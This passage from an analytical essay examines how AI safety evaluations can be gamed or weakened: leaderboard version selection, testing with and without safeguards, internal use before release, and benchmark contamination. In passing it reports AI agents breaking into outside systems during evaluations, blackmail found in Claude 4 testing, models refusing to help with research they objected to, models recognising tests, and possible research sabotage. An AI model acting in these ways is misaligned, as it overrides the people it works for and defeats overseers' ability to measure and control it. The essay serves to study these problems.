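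Part of the advantage is luck. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Arena correctly answered that the margins of error overlap, so the difference is ordinary statistical noise, but a developer that can keep the higher score benefits from that noise. The margins were roughly 21 points either way. If they are the usual 95% margins, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average.

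Arena puts the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and expects it to disappear as new votes arrive. Simulations by Singh and colleagues suggest larger gains, but Arena objects that these depend on how much variation between versions the researchers assumed. A release test usually gets no new votes, so if a developer submitted several versions and kept the best result, any luck in that result would remain unless the evaluator tested the chosen version again.

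Choosing between versions that really differ can be useful. Arena argues that private tests help developers find their best model, which is a fair defence if they then release the model they tested. But the version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick that did well on Arena was not the one the public could download. Arena said in a statement, reproduced by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that the tested version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), that version gave long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons.

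heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules didn't forbid customised versions and that Meta had labelled this one "Experimental". Meta said that it was trying out many versions. When the site tested the ordinary version, it ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

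The site has since tightened its rules. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a developer that wants a public score before release must confirm in writing that it will release an identical model. If the released model differs, the site removes it from the ranking until the site can test the public version. Developers may still test several versions privately. A safety evaluator could easily require the same written confirmation, but it would also need to know about every version the developer had tried.

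### Testing with and without safeguards

The most important difference between the versions of a model used in safety testing is often whether the safeguards are on. A model with its safeguards on may refuse a dangerous request that it could easily answer without them. A test without safeguards measures what the model could do for an attacker who got past them, but not how hard they are to get past. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, therefore want developers to report results both with and without safeguards. The table summarises how they would use the two results.

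| Without safeguards | With safeguards | What they recommend |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous capability found | Refuses dangerous requests | Release is probably safe, even with published weights |
| No dangerous capability found | Often complies | Release may be safe, but the safeguards need work before a more capable model arrives |
| Dangerous capability | Refuses dangerous requests | Offer the model only through a controlled service, and protect the weights from theft |
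| Dangerous capability | Often complies | Strengthen the safeguards before any release |

Bowen and colleagues illustrated this with four models in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025). OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o each answered 70% to 75% of a set of chemistry questions correctly. When the questions were turned into openly dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied about half the time and o1 less than 15% of the time, a difference that a test of knowledge alone would have missed. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro also refused most requests but answered only 45% of the questions correctly, so a test of refusals alone would have missed the gap in knowledge between it and o1. This was only a demonstration, since they had no access to models without safeguards and had to use chemistry questions mild enough not to trigger refusals.

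Which version the evaluator tests also affects what a gate encourages developers to invest in. If the evaluator tests the model only without safeguards, better safeguards can't improve the result, so the test gives the developer no reason to invest in them. If the evaluator tests it only with safeguards, a filter that blocks the evaluator's requests may be enough to pass, even if an attacker could get round it in minutes. Testing both ways, and giving skilled people time to attack the safeguards, comes closest to rewarding protection that works.

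In early 2025, Bowen and colleagues found that few developers published results for their models both with and without safeguards, and that outside evaluators mostly tested models with safeguards. OpenAI had reported both for o1. Anthropic reported results only for versions that seldom refused, and Google only for Gemini with its safeguards on. Outside evaluators have since gained better access, and the British institute has tested OpenAI's models both ways.

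### Use inside the company

A developer can use a model for months before releasing it. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025, describes three dangers during that period. Somebody could steal the model, an employee could misuse it, or the model could pursue goals that nobody intended, for example by sabotaging research. The danger of theft begins as soon as the model exists and continues even if the company stops using it. A test at release comes too late to address these dangers, a point that Brundage and colleagues also make in their case for audits. METR still considers testing before release necessary, because it can prevent harm by outside users.

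Internal use also weakens a gate's effect on safety investment, because a developer whose model fails the test loses the revenue from customers but can still use the model to write code or do research. Suppose that half of the low-loss developer's release value of 10 comes from internal use and doesn't depend on passing. In the screening model, with the same error rates as before, it then chooses s = (0.6 × 5 + 0.3 × 4)/20 = 0.21. The gate therefore raises its safety investment only from 0.20 to 0.21, compared with 0.36 when all the value depended on passing. The evaluator also can't stop an accident inside the company.

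In July 2026, OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke into outside systems during the companies' own evaluations. This supports METR's argument but complicates its advice to test earlier. The evaluations gave the agents both a reason to attack and a way out of the test environment, so earlier tests need strong containment too.

METR recommends that developers forecast what a model will be able to do before training it, and test for dangerous capabilities at least before most employees start using it. It also wants them to secure a model's weights before building a more powerful one, monitor internal use, and protect whistleblowers. Some later measures, such as the White House Accord's controls on training and OpenAI's stronger containment for GPT-6.2, partly cover these recommendations. The American hacking framework lets officials see a model before its first trusted partners do, but employees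 may have been using it long before that.

Outside evaluators have also begun to test for dangers from a company's internal use of its models. UK AISI gave several Anthropic and OpenAI models, including a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, simulated safety research that they could have sabotaged. None did, although the preview and Sonnet 4.5 often refused to help with research they objected to. Such a test can come too late even before release if the company has already given the model real research to do.

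Results like these are harder to interpret when models recognise that they are being tested. *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, a talk summary published by FAR.AI, reports that models such as Sonnet 4.5 do so in 54% to 80% of cases. The researcher Alexa Pan argues that this recognition explains part of Sonnet 4.5's better behaviour in alignment tests, and that training on such tests seems to have contributed to the recognition.

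### How far the remedies go

Keeping questions private is the usual way to prevent training on them, but it doesn't guarantee a good test. When OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, where it had found much less contamination. Scores on the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too and withdrew its recommendation. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, because some checks reject correct solutions and others accept incomplete ones.

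OpenAI found these faults because it could read the tasks. AI agents examined each suspect task, and five engineers reviewed it separately. Outsiders can't do this with a secret benchmark such as the American one for hacking. If a secret test of dangerous capabilities rejected correct solutions, models would look less dangerous than they are, and the miss rate would rise without anyone outside noticing. An evaluator could reduce this risk by letting a few independent experts review the questions under confidentiality rules.

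Questions may not stay private once an evaluator uses them. Singh and colleagues point out that a developer that runs its model on its own servers can collect every prompt that Chatbot Arena sends to it. A safety evaluator that tests through the same kind of connection reveals its questions in the same way. To guard against this, the evaluator can run the model on its own computers, get a binding promise that the developer won't keep the prompts, or write new questions each time. OpenAI favours tasks that experts write privately, but says that writing them takes a lot of resources.

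Testing during development has had at least one clear success. Claude 4 was the first model family whose alignment Anthropic assessed during training, and the assessment revealed problems including blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues say it was then clear that the company needed to improve its safety training, which it has since changed substantially. This is good evidence that a test can lead a developer to do more safety work. But the test was Anthropic's own, so it doesn't show that an outside test would have the same effect, and Kutasov and colleagues don't say what the work cost.

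Audits of developers' practices could cover both internal use and the choice of versions. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to combine regular reviews with automatic monitoring and extra checks after a new release or a serious incident. An audit's conclusions would lapse once the facts behind them changed, which would help when a developer alters safeguards after the test. Auditors could also see how many versions the developer had tried and what it had trained them on. This is still mostly a proposal, and there are no results showing whether such audits change what developers spend.

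Developers also have their own reasons to want accurate tests. OpenAI says it uses evaluation results in its release and safety decisions, and it twice published faults in benchmarks it had recommended. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on a test can make misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer, which would give Anthropic a false picture of its own models. A company that cares about this will keep some tests out of its training, but they needn't be the ones an outside evaluator uses. A developer could keep reliable private tests for its own decisions while training its models on questions like the evaluator's. The evaluator could detect this by comparing its results with the developer's internal ones, if the developer shared them.
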